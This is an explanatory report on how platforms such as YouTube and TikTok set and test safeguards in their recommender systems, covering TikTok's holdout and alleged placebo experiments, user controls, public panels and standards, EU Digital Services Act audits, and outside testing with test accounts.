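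PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* summarises a September 2026 interview with Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube. Viewers complain in surveys that they see the same recommendations too often, so his team ran a live experiment that limited recommendations of any one video to eight per person. Beaupré did not give the result, but said that people sometimes engage with a video when it is recommended again. He also said that a redesign of the desktop homepage would not have launched if it had reduced viewing.

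If a company applies that test to a legal duty, how much viewing it is willing to lose can determine how strict the rule is. For example, engineers might find that a strict cap on dieting videos lowers viewing by 0.3%, then loosen it until the loss is 0.1%. The company could still truthfully say it has a measure against repetition. To see what happened, an auditor would need records of every version the company tried and its reasons for choosing one.

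US lawsuits have made some of these records public. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes internal documents about a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after an hour. In tests, it reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. An executive called the app's break reminders a good talking point but "not altogether effective". The documents also show that the app prioritised attractive people, a content rule that no legislator had asked for. State lawyers picked these extracts to support their case, so the full documents might give a more favourable picture.

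Staff responsible for safety do not necessarily control the recommender. In its complaint, Massachusetts quotes TikTok's head of child safety policy, who worried that the algorithm's strength could keep children from sleeping, eating and spending time with other people. Former members of TikTok's safety team told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2023 that the company expected them to make the app safer without letting them understand how the algorithm worked or how to change it.

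### YouTube's safety layers

YouTube has been adding safety rules to its recommender since 2011, when it built classifiers to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations. It began demoting sensational tabloid material in 2015, and in 2016 it started removing videos likely to show minors in risky situations. By 2019, executives were also talking about rewarding content for "responsibility" (Fortune, 2019). YouTube began demoting borderline videos that year.

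These measures seem to have reduced viewing on YouTube very little. When it demoted tabloid-type videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. The company says most viewers do not want borderline videos either. In the US, demoting them led to a 70% drop in the time people spent on recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to.

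One reason the borderline rule reduced total viewing so little is that it covers few videos. In *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube*, the company estimated that the change would apply to less than 1% of its content. If such videos had made up 1% of all viewing, a 70% cut would have lowered the total by 0.7%, or by less if people had watched other videos instead. A limit on a popular theme could reduce viewing much more. All of these figures come from YouTube, which has an incentive to publicise safeguards that had little effect on viewing.

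In 2012 YouTube accepted an immediate 20% fall in views when it began to optimise for watch time as well as clicks. The company presents this as a choice in favour of viewers. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, note a second explanation, that watch time converts more directly into advertising. Both may be true, so the episode is weak evidence that YouTube would accept as large a loss for a safety rule.

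The 0.5% target is an average, so like the platform-wide caps discussed earlier, it could hide heavy exposure among a few users. The Popular Science article *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* describes research finding that most users do not see hateful videos, but that the site can still reinforce the echo chambers of those who do.

### The TikTok holdout experiment

In December 2021, TikTok announced a new protection against repetitive feeds without mentioning that some users would not get it. By early 2022, the company had introduced it for 90% of US users and withheld it from the other 10%, then about 15 million people.

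The main evidence is a 14-page internal review from March 2023. It is under a court seal, so the public knows it only through journalists' reports, chiefly a Bloomberg Businessweek article published on 4 August 2026. The blog No One Planned This reprints that article in its post *The Headline Shook Me*.

Members of TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote the review after Bloomberg asked about a 16-year-old user who had died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly placed his account in the group without the protection, and the staff wrote that it did not apply to him "by design". They found that his feed had become repetitive and focused on depressive themes. Of the 7,563 recommended videos they examined, almost 10% broke TikTok's rules. Another 73% had depressive themes but broke no rules, so even a perfect filter for banned content would have left them in the feed.

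The staff also explained the decision to leave so many people unprotected, calling it "a delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily active users and "core metrics", according to Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*. TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended. These explanations can both be true, because a company can use the same control group to measure safety and engagement.

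To prevent further incidents, the review recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1% of users and keeping each user in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. An update warned that a group one-tenth the size would still leave at least 1.8 million US users without the protection. TikTok says it has since refined its tests but has not explained how.

The review does not establish that the protection would have prevented the death. Nobody can tell from one account what its feed would have contained with the protection, and TikTok has not published the experiment's results. In May 2023 the company told Congress that it did not believe its platform had caused any user to die by suicide. Members of Congress had asked it to list all cases in which A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, had harmed users. TikTok replied that its content rules also apply during tests,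 and did not mention the experiment. A judge dismissed the family's lawsuit in 2025, after TikTok invoked Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. An appeal is pending.

US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) sent TikTok 13 questions on 19 August, with a deadline of 1 September. They accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but objected that TikTok seemed preoccupied with engagement and had included minors in the experiment. They asked whether the company had assessed the risks beforehand, what the experiment had shown about the protection, and which other safety features TikTok had withheld from users since 2019. The answers would settle much of what is still unknown. The day after the deadline, *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026) reported on Blumenthal's demand for answers.

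The senators are also promoting the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Blackburn argues that this duty would help prevent such experiments. In *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, Reddick (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass in the current session because lawmakers disagree about the duty.

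### New York's allegations and TikTok's reply

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in October 2024 under a state anti-fraud law. She accused the company of misleading the public about how well its safety tools work (City & State, 2024). In May 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *TikTok's Motion to Dismiss Denied by NY State Court*, 2025). James filed an amended complaint under seal at the end of August 2026, and its new claims became public on 7 October.

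Some of these claims concern the experiment Bloomberg had reported. Others are new, and no court has ruled on them. James alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly ran placebo tests on "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations. Thousands of users, including teenagers and children, allegedly turned the tool on but received a version that did nothing. TikTok allegedly compared them with users of the working version to see how the tool affected time on the app and advertising revenue. James also alleges that even the working version reset recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok had told users otherwise.

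A TikTok product manager objected to the placebo tests, according to the complaint described in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026). The manager wrote that the feature was about "transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

TikTok broadly denies New York's claims. In a court filing, it confirmed that some users in its tests may continue "to receive the original experience", but denied that this makes the app less safe for them, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). The two sides are comparing the control group's feed with different baselines. That feed was no worse than before the protection existed, but if the protection worked, the feed was less safe than the one TikTok was already giving everyone else.

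The placebo tests, if they happened as alleged, are harder to defend than the holdout. The users had asked for a change and believed they had received it, so they had less reason to try something else, such as taking a break from the app. TikTok could have told a control group that the tool was not available to them yet, which would have given the company a comparison without deceiving anyone.

### For and against holdout groups

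A holdout group is often the only reliable way to learn whether a safeguard works. If TikTok had introduced its protection for everyone at once and repetitive feeds had then become rarer, the cause might have been the protection, a change in what people were posting, or the end of the school holidays. Safeguards can also fail or backfire, and if a company could never withhold one, the company and its auditors would have to rely on weaker evidence to find out. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants regulators to encourage long-term holdout experiments for this reason.

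The objection to such tests is that they expose some people to a risk they did not agree to and may never learn about. A former team leader in TikTok's safety department told Bloomberg that the tests are common in the industry, but that this control group was much too large and should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos.

Some arithmetic supports his point about size. When the rest of the users form a much larger comparison group, the number of people a holdout group needs is roughly

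n = 7.84 × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much users vary. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose 1% of users fall into a narrow feed without the safeguard, and the company wants to know whether the safeguard halves that share. Then σ² is 0.01 × 0.99, δ is 0.005, and a group of about 3,100 people is enough.

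Now suppose users spend an average of 60 minutes a day in the app, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. To detect a change of 0.1%, or 0.06 minutes, the company would need about 7.8 million people. Engineers can reduce this number considerably by averaging over several weeks and adjusting for each person's earlier habits. But a group of 15 million still seems better suited to measuring tiny changes in engagement than to finding out whether a safeguard works. Measuring very rare harms would also require enormous groups, but then the company should explain which harm it is measuring.

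Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* finds the 90/10 split odd, because companies usually try a new feature on a small group first. The internal review describes a "backtest", in which a company introduces a change widely and keeps some users on the old version to "validate the gains", which may explain the split. That makes it less likely that TikTok was waiting for the results before deciding whether to protect most users. It also weakens the case for such a large control group, since the company had already judged the protection good enough for 90% of users. Pixel Envy asks whether TikTok would have withdrawn the protection if engagement had fallen, but nobody outside the company can answer that.

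The review's recommendations would reduce the risk but not remove it. If TikTok ran tests all year on 1% of users and chose new people every week, up to 52% of users would each spend a week without the protection, instead of 10% spending the whole year without it. Total unprotected time would fall by 90%. But a week is too short to measure effects that build up over months, which is the purpose of long-term holdouts. Excluding minors would also make the tests less informative, because results from adults may not apply to teenagers.

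Companies could avoid part of this conflict by comparing two versions of a safeguard, such as limits of three and five dieting videos an hour, so that everyone has some protection. They could also set a level of harm at which the test must stop. TikTok's staff described the trade-off between safety and measurement, and they decided it without anyone outside the company. When a test leaves minors without a safeguard, there is a good case for having an outsider approve its size and length beforehand.

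### Letting users decide

The simplest way to share the decision is to let users tell the recommender what they want, though the company would still decide which controls exist and how much each one affects recommendations. YouTube lets people remove unwanted recommendations, choose topics and clear their watch history. It also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five.

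Most people do not answer the surveys, so for most users the "stated preference" is the company's estimate, produced by a model that predicts what they would have said. Suppose the model predicts that a user will watch one video for ten minutes, with a 30% chance of a high rating, and another for five minutes, with an 80% chance. Multiplying the time by the chance gives 3 valued minutes for the first video and 4 for the second, so the second ranks higher. This improves on ranking by viewing time alone if the predictions are good.

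In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used test accounts to watch many videos on one topic, then tried different ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Pressing the "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a video. In a survey of 300 US adults who use YouTube, 44% did not know the button existed.

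The main objection is that controls help least where the risk is greatest, because a teenager absorbed in dieting videos may not want fewer of them. The company also decides which controls to offer. In June 2026, for example, YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its short videos, with a heart, according to PPC Land. Supporters can reply that controls need not be the only protection. A regulator could set a minimum level of protection for everyone and leave the rest of the feed to the user. Someone would still have to test whether the controls work, as the allegations about Algo Refresh show.

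### Feeds run by someone else

A more ambitious proposal is to let users choose who ranks their feed. The platform would supply the posts, and a newspaper, a charity or a software company would decide their order. The social network Bluesky has allowed this since 2023, when it introduced custom feeds that anyone can build and others can follow. A parent could pick a feed that limits repetition, without waiting for the platform or a regulator to set the limit.

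The browser-extension experiments described earlier partly tested this idea. They show that third-party ranking is technically possible on a desktop computer. They provide less evidence about demand, because the researchers recruited the participants, and in the largest trial thousands of people removed the extension within a week.

The main objection is that the platform can make outside ranking difficult or impossible. Gamba and colleagues draw a parallel with ad blockers. In 2019 Google announced new rules for extensions to its Chrome browser. Under the old rules, an ad blocker could inspect each request a page made and cancel it. Under the new ones, it has to give the browser a limited list of instructions in advance, and the browser carries them out. Google cited security and performance, and developers disagree about how much blocking power was lost. But Google, which sells advertising,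 changed what ad blockers could do without banning them. A video platform could similarly redesign its app so that nobody else can reorder the feed.

Legislators could respond by giving users a right to connect outside services. Firefox kept the older extension system, so users of ad blockers could switch to it. Moving to another social network is harder because friends and favourite creators may not follow. Gamba and colleagues expect the same conflict over AI agents that filter feeds for their users. They point out that platform providers sit on the governing board of the foundation responsible for a widely used standard for such agents, while user organisations have no formal standing there.

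Better individual feeds could also weaken public pressure for common rules. Gamba and colleagues found that as spam filters substantially improved inboxes, the organised ability to challenge how companies filter email collapsed. If the most concerned parents moved their children to safer feeds, platforms might face less pressure to improve the default feed for everyone else.

### Votes and representative panels

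Some choices, such as how much repetition a platform should allow in teenagers' feeds by default, affect people who never open the settings. The public could make these choices by voting, or through a panel of randomly selected people who hear evidence and discuss the question before deciding.

Facebook used to let users vote on changes to its governing documents, but the result bound the company only if at least 30% of users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing such votes, and 88% of them were against. Turnout was below 0.1% of Facebook's roughly one billion users, and a binding result required about 300 million votes, so the company went ahead with the changes. The threshold was unrealistic, but the voters were also self-selected and may not have represented other users.

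Random selection avoids that problem without a large turnout. A simple random sample of 1,000 people estimates the share of the public who support an option to within about 3 percentage points, if most of those invited take part. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The event showed that a company can organise a discussion on this scale, but it did not cover recommenders, and its recommendations did not bind Meta.

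A panel on recommenders would need a question that ordinary people can answer. Few could choose a value for an entropy score, but panelists could compare sample feeds with two, five or ten dieting videos an hour and learn how much each limit would reduce viewing. They could then decide how much repetition is acceptable, and engineers could work out how to achieve it. YouTube's evaluators, by contrast, judge videos according to guidelines that the company wrote.

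Critics can fairly object that the company chooses the question, supplies the evidence and may ignore the answer. A regulator could reduce this problem by running the panel itself and requiring platforms to adopt the panel's limit or publish their reasons for refusing. This arrangement would work better within one country than across a global platform, whose users disagree about what children should see.

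### Independent and public-service standards

An outside body could also write a standard for many platforms, for example by defining "repetition" and the period over which to measure it. The standard would make platforms' results comparable, which no single company's internal rule can do. Each company would still choose its own algorithm.

It matters who sits on such a body. In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, whose founders included Google, advertising associations and publishers, published standards for unacceptable ads based on consumer surveys. From 2019 Google's Chrome browser enforced them automatically for all its users. Gamba and colleagues point out that consumer organisations had no formal representation in the coalition and no independent body reviewed its decisions. The standards may well have removed some of the worst ads, but they left Google, the largest seller of online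 advertising, with much of the power to decide which ads were acceptable.

EasyList, a public list of ad-blocking rules maintained by volunteers, shows that a more open process is possible. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can argue for a change or start a rival list. But about 90% of the list's rules for blocking page resources went unused in typical browsing, and mistakes could last for weeks or months. Such delays would be more serious in a recommender, where a mistaken rule could hide videos by people recovering from an eating disorder, than in an ad blocker, where it might stop a page from loading.

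A platform could also adopt aims for its news recommendations like those of public-service broadcasters, whose remit includes duties such as informing the public and serving minorities. But the interviews at Dutch public-service organisations described earlier show that people who share a mission can still disagree about what a diverse selection is, so someone would have to decide how to measure diversity in line with that mission.

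The main objection to public standards is that they could give governments influence over what people see, as China's rules on "mainstream values" openly do. Supporters can reply that a standard may specify how to measure repetition without specifying which opinions to promote, and that a body independent of ministers could write it. But even a neutral-sounding measure needs a list of themes, and including "sadness" or "immigration" on it is a judgement about content. Gamba and colleagues found that users kept more influence where they could formally challenge such decisions, as they can when the US financial regulator, the SEC, makes rules. To allow such challenges, the body writing a feed standard would need to publish the list of themes in draft, answer objections, and give creators and users a way to appeal.

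## Annual audits by hired firms

A limit on repetition is of little use unless someone outside the company checks that the platform follows it. Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Private firms carry out these audits, and each audited company chooses and pays its own auditor.

### The terms of an audit

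An audit covers the platform's duties under the DSA, from handling complaints to assessing systemic risks, and any commitments it has made under the DSA's voluntary codes of conduct. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data, including data about its algorithms. The auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and it must not have sold the platform other services on the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, but the platform can replace it sooner.

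The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how firms must perform these audits. It requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which is high but not absolute. The auditor needs enough evidence to be confident in each conclusion but does not have to check every decision the platform made.

For each duty, the auditor can give a positive opinion (the platform complied), a positive opinion with comments (it complied but should improve something) or a negative opinion (it did not comply). An auditor who cannot get enough evidence issues a disclaimer of opinion. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is normally negative if the opinion on any duty is negative. In the second round of audits, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative. A platform can fail overall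 because it sent some notifications late, so readers can learn little about its recommender from the overall opinion.

If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out, or why it refuses. The platform must publish the audit within three months of completion, and the Commission can consider the results when it supervises the platform, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission has to establish a breach itself, so a negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine.

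### Auditing a cap on dieting videos

Most auditors follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than the audit of past financial accounts. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that 17 of the 19 first-round audits used it. KPMG performs some of these audits, so its analyses are a useful source of figures but not a neutral assessment of audit quality.

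*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five techniques that auditors borrow from financial auditing for this work: inspection, observation, inquiry, confirmation and re-performance.

Inspection means examining documents, settings and samples of code. An auditor can use it to check whether the cap exists, whether it is actually set to three, and whether some users are exempt. For example, someone who inspected TikTok's experiment settings in early 2022 could have found that 10% of US users lacked its protection against repetitive feeds. But inspecting the code would not show how many dieting videos the classifier fails to recognise.

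Observation means watching staff carry out a procedure, such as approving a change to the recommender. It can show that the approval step exists, but staff may follow it more carefully when an auditor is watching. Inquiry means asking questions, usually of managers. It is a quick way to learn why the company chose three videos rather than two, but the auditor needs records to back up the answer. Confirmation means getting evidence directly from a third party. A contractor that labels videos could confirm which definition of "dieting" the platform gave it, but few outsiders know how the platform ranks videos.

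In re-performance, the auditor carries out a procedure independently. For the cap, the auditor could sample teenagers' viewing records and count the dieting videos in each hour. This comes closest to testing what users saw. However, a count based on the platform's own labels would repeat any mistakes in them, so the auditor would also need to relabel some of the videos.

All five techniques usually rely on samples. Suppose 2% of the changes to a recommender in a year break the cap. An auditor who examines 25 changes at random has a 60% chance of missing all the faulty ones, and would need to examine roughly 150 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Financial auditors can tolerate small samples better because a payment system that worked in March will usually work in April, whereas engineers may retrain a recommender many times in between.

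Auditors also distinguish between testing a company's controls, such as an alarm that goes off when the cap fails, and "substantive" testing of whether the company met the duty. KPMG found that about 80% of first-round procedures were substantive or a mix of both, and recommended that platforms strengthen their controls. An auditor can do substantive testing without examining the feed, for example by reading the terms and conditions to confirm that they list the recommender's main parameters.

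### Four platforms, the same duties

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The auditors' methods differed considerably, even within EY.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works, Article 27(3) | Compared recommendations before and after changing an option | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not determine whether the options worked throughout the period |
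| Show minors no ads based on profiling, Article 28(2) | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Left age detection unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
| Do not target ads using sensitive data, Article 26(3) | Checked that advertisers cannot select such data | Noted that contracts make the data controller responsible | Tested whether the system blocks ads containing banned keywords |

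EY's test of YouTube's feed options was the only one of these that examined what the recommender did. Chapman (*From Ambiguity to Accountability*, 2025) considers it the most robust approach of the first round. The test showed that the options affected the feed, but not by how much. If changing an option replaced one video in 20, an auditor could truthfully report that the option influenced the feed.

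EY confirmed that Facebook and Instagram users could find the feed options. Holznagel notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that, according to campaigners, the choice of a feed without profiling did not last. EY did not mention this problem. A tester could probably have found it by choosing the option, leaving the app and coming back later.

KPMG was more open about what it did not know. It wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to TikTok's recommenders, so it could not determine whether users' choices had properly altered the feed throughout the period. This gap is serious because an option that worked in the week of the test may have failed after a later change. In its analysis of the first round, KPMG advised platforms to keep a central record of all their recommenders.

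Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions where they acknowledged gaps in the evidence, while YouTube's and Meta's auditors reached positive ones despite comparable difficulties. A platform could therefore get a more favorable audit if its auditor was less frank about such gaps.

Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the audits, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. They also have some reason to stress the weaknesses of the current method, because they propose an alternative in which automated test accounts imitate users. But they cite a good example of why a platform's own explanation of its recommender is not enough. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

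### No opinion while the Commission investigates

Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, bear more directly on repetitive feeds than the options in Articles 27 and 38 do. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert reviewed all 19 first-round audits. Only X received negative opinions on these articles. They concerned Article 34(2), which covers how features such as the recommender influence the risks, and Article 35(1), which covers reducing them. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers. That leaves 14 services with positive opinions, with or without comments.

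Most of these opinions were about procedure. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk, but it is unclear from its report whether EY questioned them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, which a platform could adopt without changing its feed. They did not judge whether any feature launched that year should have had one.

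EY also wrote in its YouTube audit that it gave no opinion or assurance about how the platform's algorithms were designed, run or monitored. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel regards this as an admission of defeat. A milder reading is that EY examined the algorithms as far as each legal duty required and would not vouch for them beyond that. Even so, it is hard to see how an auditor could judge whether a platform has assessed the risks of its recommender's design without forming an opinion on that design.

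The four disclaimers followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a platform's compliance with a duty if the Commission is investigating it, because the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook for this reason, and KPMG gave none on six at TikTok. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows such gaps, and notes that EY said Meta had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

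The coalition's reasoning is weak because an auditor can never be sure that nobody else holds relevant evidence. Auditors also have a right to the platform's data, and could give an opinion based on it while stating that an investigation is under way. The Commission could still disagree, as an appeal court sometimes does with a lower court.

In the first round of audits, for example, KPMG declined to judge TikTok's compliance with Articles 34 and 35. On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found under the same articles that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of rabbit holes in its "For You" feed. According to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), the finding concerns repeated recommendations of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. TikTok can still contest the finding, but an audit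 opinion on those articles could have given the public an outside assessment two years earlier.

### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did not follow the industry guidance. It gave opinions, including the two negative opinions, on duties that the Commission was investigating. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but did not produce it.

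FTI also criticised X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves up more borderline posts but limits how widely they spread. X treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up could also create risk.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the open investigation and the chance that the Commission would interpret the law differently. For the second round, X hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating. AliExpress was the only other service among the original 19 to change its auditor.

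Albert asks whether this is audit capture, in which auditors become too dependent on the companies they examine. X's motive is unknown, but a platform that wanted to avoid another critical opinion could have done the same. The change also weakened FTI's work, because the new audit could not show whether X had fixed the problems.

Chapman reports that FTI could not carry out its planned substantive testing of X's recommender options because it lacked the audit resources. FTI's negative opinions on systemic risk concerned gaps in X's assessments, not measurements of what people saw in their feeds.

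### The second and third rounds

The platforms published the second round of audits in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and describes a steady improvement. The share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. No opinion on the recommender duties in Articles 27 and 38 was negative, whereas 13% to 25% were in the first round, depending on the duty. The auditors' main remaining complaint was that platforms do not explain clearly enough how they weight recommender parameters.

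The table shows the results for duties related to recommenders. For comparison, it also includes the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the recommender's main parameters, Article 27(1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling, Article 38 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
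| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the recommender and other factors influence them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Report decisions promptly, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

On the duty to reduce risks under Article 35(1), auditors gave seven positive opinions, ten with comments and two negative ones, and left four cases without a conclusion. They reached no conclusion on several social media platforms because of open investigations, so they did not judge compliance with this duty at some of the services where the Commission had concerns.

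Platforms may have improved since the first round, but these figures do not show by how much, because four of the services were new, X had changed its auditor, and auditors may have become easier to satisfy. KPMG's method also affects the totals, because where an auditor gave one opinion on a whole article, KPMG counted it for every duty in that article. At least one of KPMG's figures must be wrong. It puts the share of positive opinions with comments on Article 38 in the first round at 1%, but a single service out of 19 would be about 5%.

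Platforms have begun to publish the third round of reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted on 1 December that some documents were still missing. It found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with the Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors. Meta, for example, stated that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the journal Compact, had predicted that platforms could use the guidelines as benchmarks and that auditors could then challenge how platforms applied them.

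FTI also audits Pornhub and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its whole site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI rejected that argument. The case shows that an auditor can reject a paying client's reasoning and keep the client, and that a platform can receive a negative opinion and continue as before.

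The number of audited services will grow because the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### Missing benchmarks or dependent auditors?

Critics offer two main explanations for the lenient opinions on systemic risk. One is that the auditors depend on their clients. EY, Deloitte and KPMG performed 17 of the first 19 audits, and all three had reason to want to be hired again. The other is that auditors had no standard to apply, which is also the firms' defence. EY wrote in its Facebook audit that the company had to supplement many obligations with its own "legal determination, benchmark and/or definition of ambiguous terms".

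The pattern of opinions partly supports this defence. In the second round, auditors gave negative opinions in 43% of cases on the fairly precise duty to report decisions promptly, but in only 5% on the vague duty to assess systemic risks. Auditors who simply wanted to please their clients would probably have been lenient on both. The authorities also gave them little help. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published a report on systemic risks with the Commission. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, notes that the report explicitly avoided giving guidance on compliance.

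The lack of benchmarks does not excuse all of the audits' shortcomings. EY and Meta agreed that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law and that Meta would define ambiguous terms. Meta, for example, defined "timely" handling of complaints as handling them within 72 hours. Holznagel objects that an auditor who accepts such definitions checks whether the company follows its own interpretation, not whether it complies with the DSA. He acknowledges that the delegated regulation is ambiguous, because it lists the platform's benchmarks among the information that auditors should use. But it also requires auditors to analyse whether measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which they have to judge for themselves.

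Relying on platforms' definitions also has practical drawbacks. KPMG found many of these definitions ambiguous or hard to audit. TikTok redacted its definition of "directly and easily accessible" from the public version of its audit, according to Chapman, so readers can't tell what standard TikTok had to meet.

Some auditors applied standards of their own. FTI used readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were clear. In the second round, an auditor gave one platform a negative opinion on manipulative design because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. These examples weaken the argument that auditors could do nothing without official benchmarks. An auditor checking compliance with Article 38 would not need a numerical benchmark to notice that a user's choice of feed does not last.

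A limit on repetition is harder. If EY accepted three dieting videos an hour and KPMG accepted five, firms hired by the platforms would in effect be setting the rule. The auditors could state their interpretation and let the Commission correct it, which would at least make the disagreement public. If a regulator set the limit, auditors would have less reason to accept whatever the client proposes.

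The Commission has taken a more favourable view of the audits than the critics have. In November 2024, one of its officials called the first round largely a success and said that auditors had "diligently" examined the platforms' inner workings (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). He also said that many companies were already correcting problems themselves. That is plausible for duties such as sending notifications and publishing complete reports, where auditors found many specific failures, but there is much less public evidence that the audits have changed a recommender.

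### Diversity

None of these analyses describes an audit that tested a diversity measure, such as the entropy of users' feeds or the number of videos on one theme in an hour. Confidential annexes could contain such a test, but auditors had little to verify. Liberties and EPD examined the second-round risk assessments of seven large services, including YouTube and TikTok, and found no measures of how varied the content shown to users was. The services also gave no baseline figures that would show whether their steps against systemic risks had worked.

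Auditors can examine diversity in the third round because, under the guidelines on minors, platforms should prioritise it among other qualities. If a company says it follows the guidelines, its auditor can ask which measure of diversity it uses, how it labels the videos, and what the score was before and after the change. The auditor could then check the company's calculation, but would have no official minimum to compare the score with.

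## Tests by regulators and researchers

Hired auditors depend on the records and staff of the company they audit. Regulators and researchers can also test a recommender from outside by using the app as a customer would and recording what it recommends, as Solarova and colleagues propose. A tester can count the dieting videos in a feed without knowing how the company trained the recommender or what reward it maximises. Testers can also ask real users for copies of their viewing histories, or ask the platform for its own records.

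### Test accounts

A legal phrase such as "harm to mental well-being" is too vague to test. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) recommend first turning it into a "risk scenario", a description of the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. In one of their examples, a young adult in a personal crisis sees too much self-harm content in a social media feed. For the dieting rule discussed earlier, the claim to test might be that a 15-year-old who watches dieting videos to the end soon gets more than three of them an hour.

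The tester then sets up accounts that differ in only one respect. Suppose 40 are registered to fictional 15-year-olds in the same country, each on a phone with no history. On a random half of the accounts, the tester watches every dieting video to the end and skips everything else after two seconds. On the other half, the control group, the tester watches randomly chosen videos for the same total time. The tester scrolls through 200 videos on each account while software records every video and its position. People then label the videos without knowing which group each came from, and the tester compares the two groups.

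If dieting videos were popular everywhere during the week of the test, a tester without the control group could mistake that for an effect of the accounts' behaviour. A third group could test a safeguard by pressing "not interested" halfway through. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which account settings and session length changed the conclusions. For example, a test that stops at 50 videos will miss narrowing that begins only after 150.

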